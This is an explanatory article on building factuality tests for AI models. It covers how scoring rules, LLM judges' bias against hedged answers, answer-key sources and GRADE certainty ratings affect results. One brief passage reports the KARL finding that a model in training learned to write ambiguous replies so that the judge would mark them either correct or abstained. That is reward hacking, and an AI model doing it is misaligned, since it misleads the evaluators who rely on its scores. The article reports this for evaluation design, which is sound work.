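| Share of stored answers that are "yes" | Model reports 0.6 | Model reports 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
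| 60% (correct key) | 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = **0.24** | 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = **0.33** |
| 90% (slanted key) | 0.9 × 0.4² + 0.1 × 0.6² = **0.18** | 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = **0.09** |

The honest model scores higher than the overconfident one with the correct key, but the overconfident model scores much higher than the honest one with the slanted key, although the claims are exactly as true as before. Both models score better with the slanted key, so the builder would see no sign of a problem in the results.

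A key with 30 false "yes" answers in 100 is an extreme case, but fewer can also reward overconfidence. If a share *k* of the stored answers are "yes" and a model always reports *r*, its average score, where lower is better, is (*r* − *k*)² + *k*(1 − *k*). The second term is the same for every model, so the best report is *r* = *k*. A report of 0.9 beats an honest 0.6 once *k* passes 0.75, which takes just over 15 false "yes" answers. With fewer than that, a report slightly above 0.6 still beats the honest one.

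Ordinary mistakes in the key are much less harmful. If copying errors change the stored answers for six true claims to "no" and for six false claims to "yes", 60 of the stored answers are still "yes", and the average scores are still 0.24 and 0.33. If instead every stored answer has the same 10% chance of flipping, the expected share of "yes" answers falls to 58%, because there are more true claims to flip. The probability that scores best also falls to 58%. This slightly favors caution, but the honest model still beats the overconfident one, 0.244 to 0.346.

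Random errors in the key that balance out don't distort the results of a proper scoring rule on average, and flipped answers spread evenly through the key pull the best report only toward 50%. Choosing sources for their firmness does distort the results, and adding questions from the same kind of source only makes the wrong ranking more certain. Right-or-wrong marking can penalize hedging even with a perfect key, because a firm "yes" to each of these claims earns 0.6 points on average and a hedge may earn nothing. A builder therefore has to fix both the sources and the scoring, since better sources don't help if the formula ignores hedges, and a better formula still rewards the wrong confidence if the key is slanted.

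### Judges that react to wording

The formulas above assume that the judge reads a reply correctly. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tests this assumption with a benchmark called EMBER. The benchmark starts with 2,000 answers to trivia and search-engine questions, written by GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, that people had already marked as correct or incorrect. GPT-4o then added phrases of certainty, such as "I am confident that", or doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but", without changing the facts in the answers. The phrases came from lists of the 20 most common of each type in model outputs, and people checked that the results read naturally.

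Five model judges received the question, the reference answer and one version of the reply. The table shows how often they accepted GPT-4's 844 correct answers.

| Judge | Plain answer | With a phrase of certainty | With a phrase of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
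| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |

When a hedge was added, GPT-4o, then one of the strongest judges available, rejected about a fifth of the correct answers it had accepted without one. The smallest judge rejected about half. GPT-4-turbo instead accepted slightly more correct answers when they were hedged. On GPT-4's incorrect answers, the hedge raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 82.1% to 88.6%, but only because GPT-4o rejected more answers of every kind. The hedge barely affected human judges, whose accuracy on a sample of 100 questions was 87.3% for plain answers and 87.0% for hedged ones.

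Lee and colleagues also had judges choose between a correct and an incorrect reply to the same instruction. GPT-4o picked the correct reply 93.3% of the time when both were plain, and 88.3% when only the correct one was hedged. The drop was smaller than in the first task, so how much hedging affects a judge may depend on the format of the test.

The bias could also reverse a ranking. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, a stronger model beat a weaker one in 58.6% of comparisons. After the researchers added hedges to the stronger model's replies, it won only 22.8%. Changing the judge's prompt helped somewhat but didn't solve the problem.

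All five judges are now old, so their individual results are mainly of historical interest. The hedges were also rather blunt. One was "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a judge could understandably mistake for a refusal. The questions all had settled answers, so the hedges expressed the speaker's doubt rather than the state of the evidence. A judge that learned to ignore the hedges in EMBER would do well on that benchmark but badly on the zinc question, where the hedge describes the evidence.

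Later work, though it tests somewhat different things, suggests that the problem persists. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) studied five reward models, which score a language model's replies during training so that it learns to produce the kind that scores well. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer cut the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five preferred the blunt version to the hedged one. Even if a test's own judge is fair, training with this bias can teach models to drop their hedges before anyone tests them. Fein and colleagues reduced the bias considerably by finding and removing the direction in each reward model's internal activity that corresponded to hedging.

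Their ideal ranking puts a plain correct answer at or above a hedged correct one. That is right for questions about a sum or a capital city, but when the evidence for a treatment is weak, the hedged answer should rank first. Anyone building a medical test would therefore need to change this standard before using it.

The evidence on newer chat models is less direct. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, for nine known biases. These 2026 chat models rarely changed their verdict when two answers swapped places, a common fault in older judges. The study also tested eight cheaper models that return a probability for each option and write no text. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered the accuracy of a typical one from 99% to 42%. Tone can therefore still overturn the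 verdicts of some current judges, but hedging was not among the nine biases, so these results don't show whether the newest chat models still have the fault seen in EMBER.

A builder can check the judge they plan to use fairly easily by taking replies that people have accepted, adding a hedge to each without changing the facts, and counting how many verdicts change. As a control, Lukassen and colleagues send the original prompt twice and subtract the changes that occur with no edit, since a judge may be inconsistent. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) uses the opposite test, in which a model rewrites a wrong answer as a statement of absolute certainty while keeping the false claim. A judge that accepts more wrong answers after this change is rewarding confidence.

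The judge should also notice when a model drops a hedge that belongs in the answer. This seems to be hard for both people and models. In the pilot study *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), the author and a model judge separately labeled 30 parts of replies, partly to find claims that went beyond the supplied material. The author agreed with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 20 of the 30 and with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 22, though 30 items are too few for a reliable error rate. When the author reread the disagreements with Haiku, he or she found three strengthened claims that the judge had missed and one case in which the judge had been right about a missing "most". Words that small also separate the Cochrane finding on zinc from an over-claim.

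### A rubric that subtracts points for vagueness

A judge may also mark hedges down because it was instructed to. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MedProbeBench*, asked 17 AI systems to write guideline chapters on 50 types of tumor. The judge, GPT-4.1, compared each chapter with the matching text from the World Health Organization's classification of tumors. The WHO text counts as 10 out of 10 by definition, and the judge subtracts points for each way the new chapter falls short of it.

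Two of the rules directly affect hedged answers. One is "Vagueness counts as deviation when the reference is specific or evidence-based", and the other begins "When uncertain, subtract points". The rubric also requires a deduction for any content weaker than the reference. It has no such rule for firmer content, although a judge could treat that as an inaccuracy.

However, the systems are instructed to write chapters that distinguish randomized trials from weaker kinds of study and "clearly reflect the strength and limitations of available evidence". A system that follows these instructions by writing "may" where the reference makes a flat statement risks losing points for it.

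The damage is probably limited in this benchmark, because only 100 of the 5,133 claims that Liu and colleagues extracted from the references concern treatment. Nearly half are descriptive facts and a fifth concern diagnosis, where a vague answer is often a worse one. For example, "various markers may be relevant" doesn't help a pathologist who needs to know which marker identifies a tumor.

Liu and colleagues also had three senior medical experts score 40 chapters with the same criteria. The experts and the judge ranked the systems in a similar order, but their scores differed by an average of 2.2 points out of 10, and the judge was stricter. The comparison doesn't show whether hedges account for any of that gap. A builder who used the rubric for questions about treatment would have more reason to worry about hedged answers being marked wrong, because the reference itself may state conclusions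 more firmly than the trials support.

### Telling a careful hedge from an evasive one

Test builders do have reasons to distrust hedges. A model that says "may" about everything is never clearly wrong, and if hedging carries no penalty, training will teach the model to hedge. *KARL* (2026), which trains models to decline questions beyond their knowledge, reports an example. When a model judge alone sorted replies into correct, incorrect and abstained, the model in training learned to write ambiguous replies. The judge could count such a reply as correct if the right answer appeared somewhere in it and as an abstention if not, so the model avoided the penalty for errors either way.

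*KARL* searched for set phrases such as "I don't know", counted those replies as abstentions, and had the judge mark everything else as right or wrong. This removes the reward for ambiguity, which makes sense for trivia. But an answer such as "may shorten a cold, though the evidence is weak" contains no such phrase, so the judge would have to mark it right or wrong. The objection to rewarding ambiguity justifies penalizing empty hedges but not all hedges, and a builder needs more than the wording of one reply to tell which are empty.

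A model's record on questions with settled answers can help show whether its hedges express real doubt. If they do, its hedged answers should be wrong more often than its firm ones. If it hedges everything to stay safe, there should be little difference. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%, so the hedges carried some information. But the wording separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of only 0.56, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. About three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge, so for these five models, missing hedges look like a bigger problem than evasive ones.

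That method can't assess hedges about the evidence, because settled questions don't call for any. To assess those hedges, the builder needs claims whose evidence ranges from strong to weak. A careful model will be firm about the well-supported claims and hedge on the others, while an evasive one will hedge on all of them.

Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, ran a controlled test of this idea with numbers in place of studies. They generated sets of predictions with a known likelihood and a known degree of uncertainty, then asked nine models, including GPT-5.4, to choose the best description from a fixed list, such as "somewhat certain" or "highly uncertain". The models usually chose the same description when they saw the same numbers again, but stronger words did not reliably go with larger numbers, especially when the models had to describe uncertainty.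 Giving them the relevant statistics directly didn't solve the problem. The models had no penalty to avoid, so a badly chosen hedge can be just a mistake in putting a quantity into words.

Another way to test a hedge is to change the penalty for errors. The strength of the zinc trials doesn't depend on how a test scores errors, so a model's description of them shouldn't either. If the "may" appears only when mistakes lose points, it probably serves to protect the model's score. The builder should change only the size of the penalty in the prompt, because in Moon's experiment a single line about the reply format moved abstention by 71 percentage points.

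It also helps if the judge checks what a reply rules out. "Zinc lozenges may shorten a cold by about two days, and the evidence is weak" could be wrong about the direction of the effect, its size or the strength of the evidence. "Zinc may affect some people's colds" fits almost any trial result. To tell the two apart and credit only the first, the judge needs an answer key that records the direction, size and certainty, and a stored "yes" records only the direction.

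## Choosing the questions and the source of the verdict

An answer key that records the direction, size and certainty of each finding takes a lot of work to build, and many questions don't need one. Before writing any verdicts, a test builder has to decide which questions need weighed evidence, and then whose judgment of that evidence to store.

### Which questions need weighing

When two careful people have read everything published on a question and still disagree, the likely reason shows what kind of answer key the question needs. If the question is about a date or a boiling point, one of them has probably made a mistake. If it is whether zinc shortens colds, they may have relied on different trials. If it is whether a shorter cold is worth some nausea, they may agree about every trial but mind nausea to different degrees.

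| Type of question | Example | What to mark the answer against |
|---|---|---|
| Stable fact | "At what temperature does water boil at sea level?" | One good reference |
| Summary of a supplied document | "Summarize this leaflet on zinc." | The document, for reference faithfulness |
| Disputed empirical question with several studies | "Do zinc lozenges shorten colds?" | A weighed key |
| Value question | "Should a health service pay for zinc lozenges?" | No stored verdict |

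A question's wording can change its type. "What did Mossad and colleagues report in 1996?" is a question of stable fact, and their paper is the best reference for it. A test builder with little time could rewrite every disputed question this way, but the test would then measure whether models know the papers and would show little about whether they give good answers about zinc. "Which drug do US guidelines recommend first?" also needs only one reference, as long as the answer key includes a date.

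Many questions people ask combine facts with personal preferences. The answer to "Should I take zinc for my cold?" depends on whether zinc works, how often it causes side effects, and how much the person minds each outcome. An answer key based on weighed evidence can cover the first two parts. For the third, the judge can penalize false statements of fact but shouldn't require a particular conclusion.

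Official medical advice often contains the same mixture. Guidelines on sore throat have conflicted because panels had different priorities. North American, French and Finnish panels recommended antibiotics because they put more weight on preventing rheumatic fever, a rare complication. Other European panels put more weight on the fact that most sore throats clear up on their own. An answer key that stored either recommendation as the true answer would present a judgment about priorities as a fact.

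Some empirical questions don't need weighing because every serious review reaches the same answer. For example, a builder can take the fact that smoking causes lung cancer from any good reference. A builder can quickly check whether a question is settled by looking in a second source for mention of conflicting results. But an answer based on only one small study needs a certainty level, even if no other study contradicts it yet.

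### Expert opinion as the source

For questions that require weighing evidence, the builder can take the verdict from experts, a clinical guideline, an existing systematic review, or a new synthesis done for the test. Each source has different weaknesses.

| Source | Coverage | Date | Independence | Regional fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion | Anything the experts will answer | Current when written, but hard to tell later what has aged | Depends on who takes part, and their reasons often go unrecorded | Reflects where the experts practice |
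| Clinical guideline | Common decisions in medical care | Each edition has a date | Panel members may have a stake in the research | Usually good in one health system and uncertain elsewhere |
| Existing systematic review | Only questions that someone has reviewed | Each review has a search date | Readers can check the method | Effects often carry over, but the trials may come from elsewhere |
| Synthesis made for the test | Any question with studies | As recent as the builder's search | The builder controls every step | The builder can choose studies to suit |

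HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known test built on expert opinion. It has 5,000 conversations about health, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped to create it. They wrote 48,562 criteria for marking the replies, each worth a number of points. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide to running the test, illustrates the scoring with a woman with diabetes who is scared of the needles she would need for insulin. A reply earns 5 points for explaining why doctors prescribe insulin, 7 for safety monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear and 4 for telling her to consult her doctor about doses. It loses 8 points for making up clinical information. A reply that earned all 22 points but also made something up would score 14 out of 22, or 64%.

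Expert opinion is a suitable basis for many of HealthBench's criteria. For example, deciding that a reply to a frightened patient should address her fear doesn't require a randomized trial. Only about a third of the criteria concern accuracy, while others concern completeness, communication or awareness of context. The lack of a stated source matters most for the accuracy criteria. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival benchmark, objects that HealthBench doesn't formally link its criteria to the evidence hierarchy, so users can't tell whether authoritative guidelines support a "correct" action.

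HealthBench gives uncertainty unusual attention. Its theme on responding under uncertainty has 1,071 conversations, more than a fifth of the total. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined 56 medical benchmarks and found that their makers had systematically neglected awareness of uncertainty. But if a HealthBench criterion rewards a reply for calling the evidence weak, users have to trust that the physician who wrote the criterion was right about the evidence.

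### What the physicians disagreed about

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether a reply met one of 34 widely used criteria. Usually, two physicians judged the same reply against the same criterion. They disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

A statistical model attributed 2.4% of the variation in these judgments to differences between strict and lenient physicians, 15.8% to differences between criteria, and the remaining 81.8% to the specific case. That last figure includes disagreement between physicians, but also cases where both physicians agreed that one reply met a criterion and another didn't. The variance due to physicians disagreeing about the same case is half the rate at which pairs disagree, or about 0.11 out of a total variance of 0.18. By this rough calculation, disagreement makes up about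 60% of all the variation, and much of the rest is ordinary differences between replies.

Borgohain and Mariathas also modeled disagreement directly and found that the choice of criterion explained only 3.6–6.9% of it. Criteria worded as value judgments drew slightly more disagreement than factual ones, but wording and length together explained about 1%. None of the 300 comparisons between medical specialties showed a clear difference.

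For a smaller set of cases, they could use labels that physicians had separately agreed on for the kind of uncertainty in each conversation:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55. Genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference, with an odds ratio of 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25). So a builder can probably reduce disagreement by adding details such as the patient's age or other medicines to the question, though this doesn't suit questions meant to test whether the model asks for them. The gain may be modest, since these labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

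The physicians in the study judged whether a reply met a criterion that somebody had already written, so their agreement doesn't show that physicians agree about unsettled medicine. Two physicians can easily agree that a reply describes the evidence for zinc as weak while disagreeing about whether the evidence is weak. A weighed key is mainly meant to help with disagreements about the evidence itself.

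### Would guidelines remove the disagreement?

Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, criticize HealthBench for relying on expert opinion, which they think risks building in regional biases and the habits of individual doctors. They are especially concerned about low- and middle-income countries, where the test has little coverage of neglected tropical diseases and its advice may conflict with local guidelines. They propose basing scores on version-controlled clinical guidelines (ones whose successive editions are tracked) that incorporate systematic reviews and GRADE ratings. Each criterion would link to a guideline, the strength of the evidence would affect the score, and local circumstances could override the general rule. The proposal concerns the rewards used to train models, but a test could use the same design.

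The HealthBench results suggest that taking criteria from guidelines would do little to reduce the disagreement that Borgohain and Mariathas measured. A guideline can't supply a patient's missing medical history, and changing the criterion seems to have only a small effect on how often physicians disagree. However, all 34 criteria came from the same physician-led project, so narrower criteria taken from guidelines might still work better.

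Zhao, Yang and colleagues provide a partial test in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (November 2026). In their benchmark, Med Evidence Bench, every criterion that makes a medical claim links to a passage in a particular version of a source. Three senior physicians who hadn't written the criteria each made 1,296 judgments on one model's replies. Zhao and colleagues compared each physician with the other two using macro-F1, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to "met" and "not met". The average was 0.904, compared with 0.57 to 0.73 for physicians in HealthBench, depending on the theme.

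Links to guidelines may not be the reason for this large gap. Zhao and colleagues also split each criterion into the smallest parts that a grader could mark separately, and used laboratory reports in which the key numbers were on the page. They calculated agreement differently too, with a fourth physician settling disagreements between the two physicians used as the reference. The physicians agreed least, with kappas of 0.48 to 0.69, about whether a reply had applied the evidence correctly to the patient, which graders can dispute even when they have a link to the right passage.

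Guidelines could help more with disagreement about what the answer key should say. They replace a physician's private view with a published one that has a date and, in a good guideline, references. Anyone who disputes the verdict can look up its source.

### How Med Evidence Bench stores its evidence

Med Evidence Bench has 1,536 items and 6,411 criteria. The items consist of 319 multiple-choice questions about guidelines, 852 short scenarios that state the clinical question, and 365 real laboratory reports in which the model has to identify the problem on its own. The sources come from a collection of about 40,000 documents.

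Each evidence record can include the issuing organization, the version, the exact passage, the patients it applies to and the region. Three other fields are kept separate:

- The tier of the source: A for current evidence-based guidelines and regulators' safety documents, B for professional consensus statements, and C for textbooks and approved hospital procedures.
- The certainty of the evidence, as the source reports it.
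- The strength of the recommendation.

Strong recommendations often lack strong evidence. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* examined 151 strong recommendations in a set of national guidelines and found that only 36% were based on evidence of high or moderate certainty. The rest were based on evidence of low or very low certainty, or on no studies at all. Some of these recommendations may still be sensible. In an emergency, for example, a panel may strongly recommend acting at once even though nobody has run a good trial. But "doctors strongly recommend this" and "strong evidence shows that this works" are different claims, and an answer key with only one field for strength can't record both.

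Physicians also matched the wording of the criteria to the certainty of the evidence, distinguishing phrases such as "suggestive of" from "diagnostic of". When guidelines conflicted and the sources didn't settle the matter, independent experts decided. So the benchmark still uses expert judgment, but mostly to choose and apply published evidence.

Ten models answered at least 97.5% of the guideline questions correctly, but they earned only 29–66% of the available points on the short scenarios and 18–45% on the laboratory reports, where any safety-critical error reduced an item's score to zero. The lower scores are partly due to the marking. On the laboratory reports, the models averaged 16.5% on criteria for matching the findings to evidence. Those criteria required a reply to name a supporting source, but the prompt asked only for an interpretation, so a correct reply could lose points for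 not citing one.

Most of the sources were Chinese guidelines or consensus statements, so a reply based on equivalent advice from another country might also have received no credit. Scores rose by about 0.06 on the 0-to-1 scale for every extra 1,000 characters in a reply. A builder could use the storage format without these marking rules.

### Problems with guidelines as a source

Guidelines on the same subject often conflict. *Recommendations for the primary prevention of atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease in primary care* (Bredehorst, González-González and colleagues, 2025) compared 26 guidelines on preventing heart disease and grouped their advice into 124 clinical questions. The recommendations were inconsistent on 65% of the questions, but most of these conflicts were fairly mild, and the recommendations were highly inconsistent on only 9% of the questions.

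Guidelines seem to differ more about how strongly to recommend something than about whether to recommend it. *Exploring the concordance of recommendations across guidelines on chest imaging* compared 44 recommendations for COVID-19 patients with reference recommendations on the same questions. Eight agreed on both direction and strength, and another 28 agreed on direction only. An answer key that stored only the direction would have matched 82% of them, and one that also required the same strength would have matched 18%. This is one topic from a pandemic in which the evidence changed quickly, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere.

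Picking the best-made guideline doesn't necessarily resolve a conflict between recommendations. *Evaluation of Clinical Practice Guidelines on Timing and Onset of Labour* (Lynch, Poprzeczny and colleagues) found that advice for women with diabetes in pregnancy varied even between guidelines of similar quality. The paper suggests that panels interpreted the same limited evidence differently. In such cases it is safer to store the underlying finding and its certainty, and note that the recommendations conflict.

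Guidelines also contain a lot of expert opinion. Gomes, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology*, reviewed 76 heart guidelines from 2013 to 2024. They found that 46% of the recommendations rested on expert opinion and only 14% on the top level of evidence. Nearly all the American guidelines reported a systematic search for studies, but only 2 of the 47 European ones did. A builder who copies recommendations without checking what supports them may only be replacing one group's expert opinion with another's.

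Panel members may also have a stake in the result. *Conflicts of interest are prevalent in clinical guidelines* describes a study by Brems and colleagues that counted people as having an intellectual conflict if they had written one of the studies under review, a related editorial or a similar guideline. By that definition, a zinc researcher on a zinc panel has a conflict but may also know the trials better than anyone else there.

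Regional gaps can persist even in a large collection. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) draws 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines and records the date, country, strength and level of evidence for each. About 88% came from Canada, the UK, Germany, the US and Australia. The collection includes guidance from the World Health Organization but none from African or Latin American countries' own institutions, so an answer key built from it would repeat much of the problem that Mutisya and colleagues want to fix.

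The choice of region and edition can change scores a lot. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built from BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for doctors with US and international editions. On topics where the editions differ, seven Gemini models scored an average of 11.1 percentage points higher when graded against the US edition than against the international one. The gap halved when the models received the matching edition, so part of it came from the models not knowing or not applying the international advice. Editions also go out of date quickly. Of 283 US topics revised between December 2025 and September 2026, 140 had changed in clinical substance.

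Even a current answer key from the right region can be a poor measure of whether an answer is true. Nine primary care physicians working without AI fully matched the BMJ key in 50.5% of 200 cases, but only 2% of their plans contained a major deviation. They lost marks mostly for omissions, and more than half of the cases involved hospital or specialist care. A factuality test should score omissions separately from false statements so that it doesn't penalize answers for being short.

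### Using an existing review or making a new one

To judge whether something works, an existing systematic review is usually a better source than a guideline. The review estimates the effect and leaves others to decide what to do, so it depends less on local costs and priorities. Wang and Chen's test uses systematic reviews, as does MedEvidence, a benchmark that compares models' conclusions with those of the reviews.

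The review has to match the question. For a question about zinc lozenges, the review that pooled only lozenge trials fits better than Cochrane's broader one. The builder should store both the review's search date and its publication date, because a trial that appeared between the two won't be in the results. The review should also suit the region, since a finding about well-nourished adults may not apply where zinc deficiency is common.

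If no suitable review exists, the builder can make a synthesis for the test. *GAPS* comes close to this by using an automated research system, based on GRADE, to write marking criteria from guidelines. A new synthesis can be up to date and answer the exact question, but it is likely to cost the most per question, and the builder controls the search, the choice of studies and the verdict. To limit the temptation to adjust these, the builder should write down the rules before seeing any model's answers and have an outsider check a sample.

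Automation also raises a problem of independence. Bergamaschi and colleagues used Gemini models to extract the advice, write the cases and grade the replies, and they tested only Gemini models. They acknowledge that this could introduce bias. If a model misreads a study while building the answer key, another model may misread it in the same way and be marked correct.

It makes sense to look first for a recent review that fits the question, and to make a new synthesis only if the question is important enough to justify the work. Guidelines are the right source for questions about what doctors in a particular country advise. Experts are most useful for writing criteria about communication and for deciding whether a finding applies to a given patient.

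### Weighed judgments outside medicine

Builders in some other fields can also start from existing assessments. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a United Nations body, attaches a level of confidence to many of its findings, so its reports can supply both a verdict and a certainty level. The reports do go out of date; the 2021 volume on physical science, for example, considered only papers that journals had accepted by the end of January that year. Governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, so a builder who wants the scientists' own wording can find it in the chapters.

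In education, the Teaching and Learning Toolkit from the Education Endowment Foundation, a British charity, estimates how many months of extra progress pupils make with approaches such as tutoring. It rates the strength of the evidence separately. The What Works Clearinghouse, which the US Department of Education set up, has reviewed studies of individual teaching programs. The Campbell Collaboration publishes systematic reviews on crime, education and social welfare. Conservation Evidence, a project based at the University of Cambridge, has expert panels rate how well various measures protect wildlife.

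These collections use different rating scales, so a builder who combines them can't treat their top ratings as equivalent. They also vary in how broadly they define a question. The Toolkit's estimate for tutoring averages many programs, so a builder shouldn't use it as the verdict on any one of them.

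## Rating how certain the evidence is

A builder who takes a verdict from a published review usually gets a certainty rating with it. That rating can be wrong for a slightly different question, so the builder needs to know what the reviewers rated and how they chose the level. Someone who makes a new synthesis has to work through the same steps themselves.

### Ranking study designs

The Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine in Oxford publishes one of the best-known evidence hierarchies. In the 2011 version, the levels for whether a treatment helps are roughly:

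- Level 1: a systematic review of randomized trials.
- Level 2: a single randomized trial, or an observational study with a dramatic effect.
- Level 3: a non-randomized study that follows treated and untreated people over time.
- Level 4: a series of cases, or a study that compares patients with past or separately chosen controls.
- Level 5: reasoning from how the body works.

The Cochrane review of zinc is level 1, as is any other review of randomized trials, even one whose trials contradict each other. The notes to the levels let users lower the rating for problems such as inconsistency, but they don't set out a procedure. The Oxford group presents the levels as a shortcut for finding the best evidence, and they work well for that. Some philosophers object to ranking study designs at all.

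GRADE also considers study design, but only to set the starting rating. The final rating applies to the body of evidence on one outcome. GRADE's rules used to be hard to look up because they were spread over 20 years of papers and some had gone out of date. *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, 2025) gives this as the reason for a seven-part *BMJ* series that sets out the essentials.

### The question and the threshold

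*Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, Agoritsas and colleagues, 2025) begins with a structured question in four parts: the population, the intervention, the comparison and the outcome. For zinc as a treatment, these are adults or children with a cold, zinc in any form, a placebo, and the number of days until the cold ends. Changing any part makes a new question, which may deserve a different rating.

The rater then decides what claim to rate. Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 2*, describe two thresholds. One is no effect, which suits the question "Does zinc shorten colds?" The other is the minimal important difference, the smallest change that patients consider important, which suits the question "Does zinc shorten colds by enough to matter?" The second threshold requires a judgment about how much is enough, and reviewers who would rather leave that judgment to others can usually choose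 the first.

The pooled estimate determines the rest of the claim. If the estimate is larger than the minimal important difference, the rater assesses the claim that the effect is important. If it is smaller, the claim is that the treatment makes little or no difference. With a threshold of no effect, the claim is usually that some benefit or harm exists. But when the estimate is close to zero, the natural claim is again "little or no difference", so the rater still needs some idea of how large an effect must be to count as important.

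The choice of threshold can change the certainty rating. In trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia, the drugs prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 52. The rating is lowered if the threshold falls within that interval.

| Threshold | Claim | Does the interval cross the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Corticosteroids reduce deaths | No |
| 5 deaths per 1,000 | They reduce deaths by an important amount | No |
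| 10 deaths per 1,000 | They reduce deaths by an important amount | Yes |

If the trials have no other problems, they give high certainty that corticosteroids reduce deaths, but only moderate certainty that the reduction is important, defined as at least 10 fewer deaths per 1,000. An answer key that stores "high" or "moderate" without the threshold is therefore ambiguous.

Guyatt and colleagues also match wording to the level of certainty. A plain statement ("improves") indicates high certainty, "likely" moderate, "may" low, and "we are very uncertain" very low. Cochrane uses "probably" for moderate certainty.

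### The starting level

Evidence from randomized trials starts at high certainty. Evidence from observational studies, in which researchers don't control who gets the treatment, starts at low certainty. People who take a treatment may differ from those who don't in ways that affect their health, and statistical adjustment may not fully correct for those differences.

Published ratings sometimes seem to break this rule. ROBINS-I, a detailed tool for assessing bias in observational studies, already accounts for such differences, so starting at low would count the same problem twice. Wider GRADE guidance therefore lets reviewers who use the tool start at high, though they usually then lower the rating a long way. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 4*, expect both approaches to lead to the same rating, but they find the tool demanding and note that review teams have often used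 its first version incorrectly.

Another exception concerns harms that hardly ever happen without the treatment. One study followed more than 97,000 people for 30 days after a colonoscopy and found bleeding in 1.64 per 1,000 and a perforated bowel in 0.85 per 1,000. Both are so rare over 30 days in people who haven't had a colonoscopy that the study provided high-certainty evidence without a comparison group.

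### Five reasons to lower the level

Risk of bias comes from flaws in how researchers ran the studies, such as letting participants know which treatment they received. The rater labels each study low-risk or high-risk and checks each group's weight in the pooled result. If the high-risk studies have more than roughly 55–65% of the weight, the rating normally drops one level. In a review of ways to get young children to eat vegetables, for example, high-risk trials had 69% of the weight.

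If low-risk studies make up a substantial share of the evidence, the rater compares their results with those of the high-risk studies. If the results are similar, the flaws probably had little effect, so the rater pools all the studies and does not lower the rating. If the results differ, the rater uses only the low-risk studies. In trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia, the estimated reduction in hospital stay was 4.4 days in the high-risk studies and 1.0 day in the low-risk studies. The reviewers used the low-risk estimate and did not lower the rating.

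Review teams disagree about how many flaws make a study high-risk, which is one reason careful raters can reach different ratings. Guyatt and colleagues describe three reviews that required one, two and three flaws respectively, and consider a threshold of one or two reasonable.

Inconsistency means that results vary between studies and nobody can explain why. Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 3*, advise raters to look at a plot of the individual results before *I*². They should check how far apart the estimates are, whether the confidence intervals overlap, and whether the estimates fall on the same side of the threshold. In 13 trials of a painkilling injection after knee surgery, *I*² was 95%, which suggests severe inconsistency. Twelve of the trials favored the injection, so the inconsistency doesn't weaken the claim that it reduces pain, but five fell short of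 the chosen 10-point difference on a 100-point scale, which weakens the claim that the reduction is important. *Misusing I2 for inconsistency, overlooking OIS for imprecision* describes two more cases in which *I*² was high but the trials' results were broadly similar.

If a difference between patients or treatments explains why results vary, the rater splits the evidence and rates each part separately. Such explanations can easily turn up by chance, so they are more credible if the reviewers named a few in advance, predicted the direction of each, and made the comparison within the same trials.

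Indirectness is a mismatch between the question and the available studies. According to *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025), most differences in age or background don't justify lowering the rating, because treatments seldom work very differently in different groups. But some mismatches are serious. Trials from 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibody drugs reduced deaths from COVID-19, but later variants of the virus largely escaped those antibodies in the laboratory. The trials became very indirect evidence about patients infected with those variants, even though the quality of the trials hadn't changed. A common mismatch is the use of a surrogate outcome, such as a blood test result, in place of how patients feel or how long they live.

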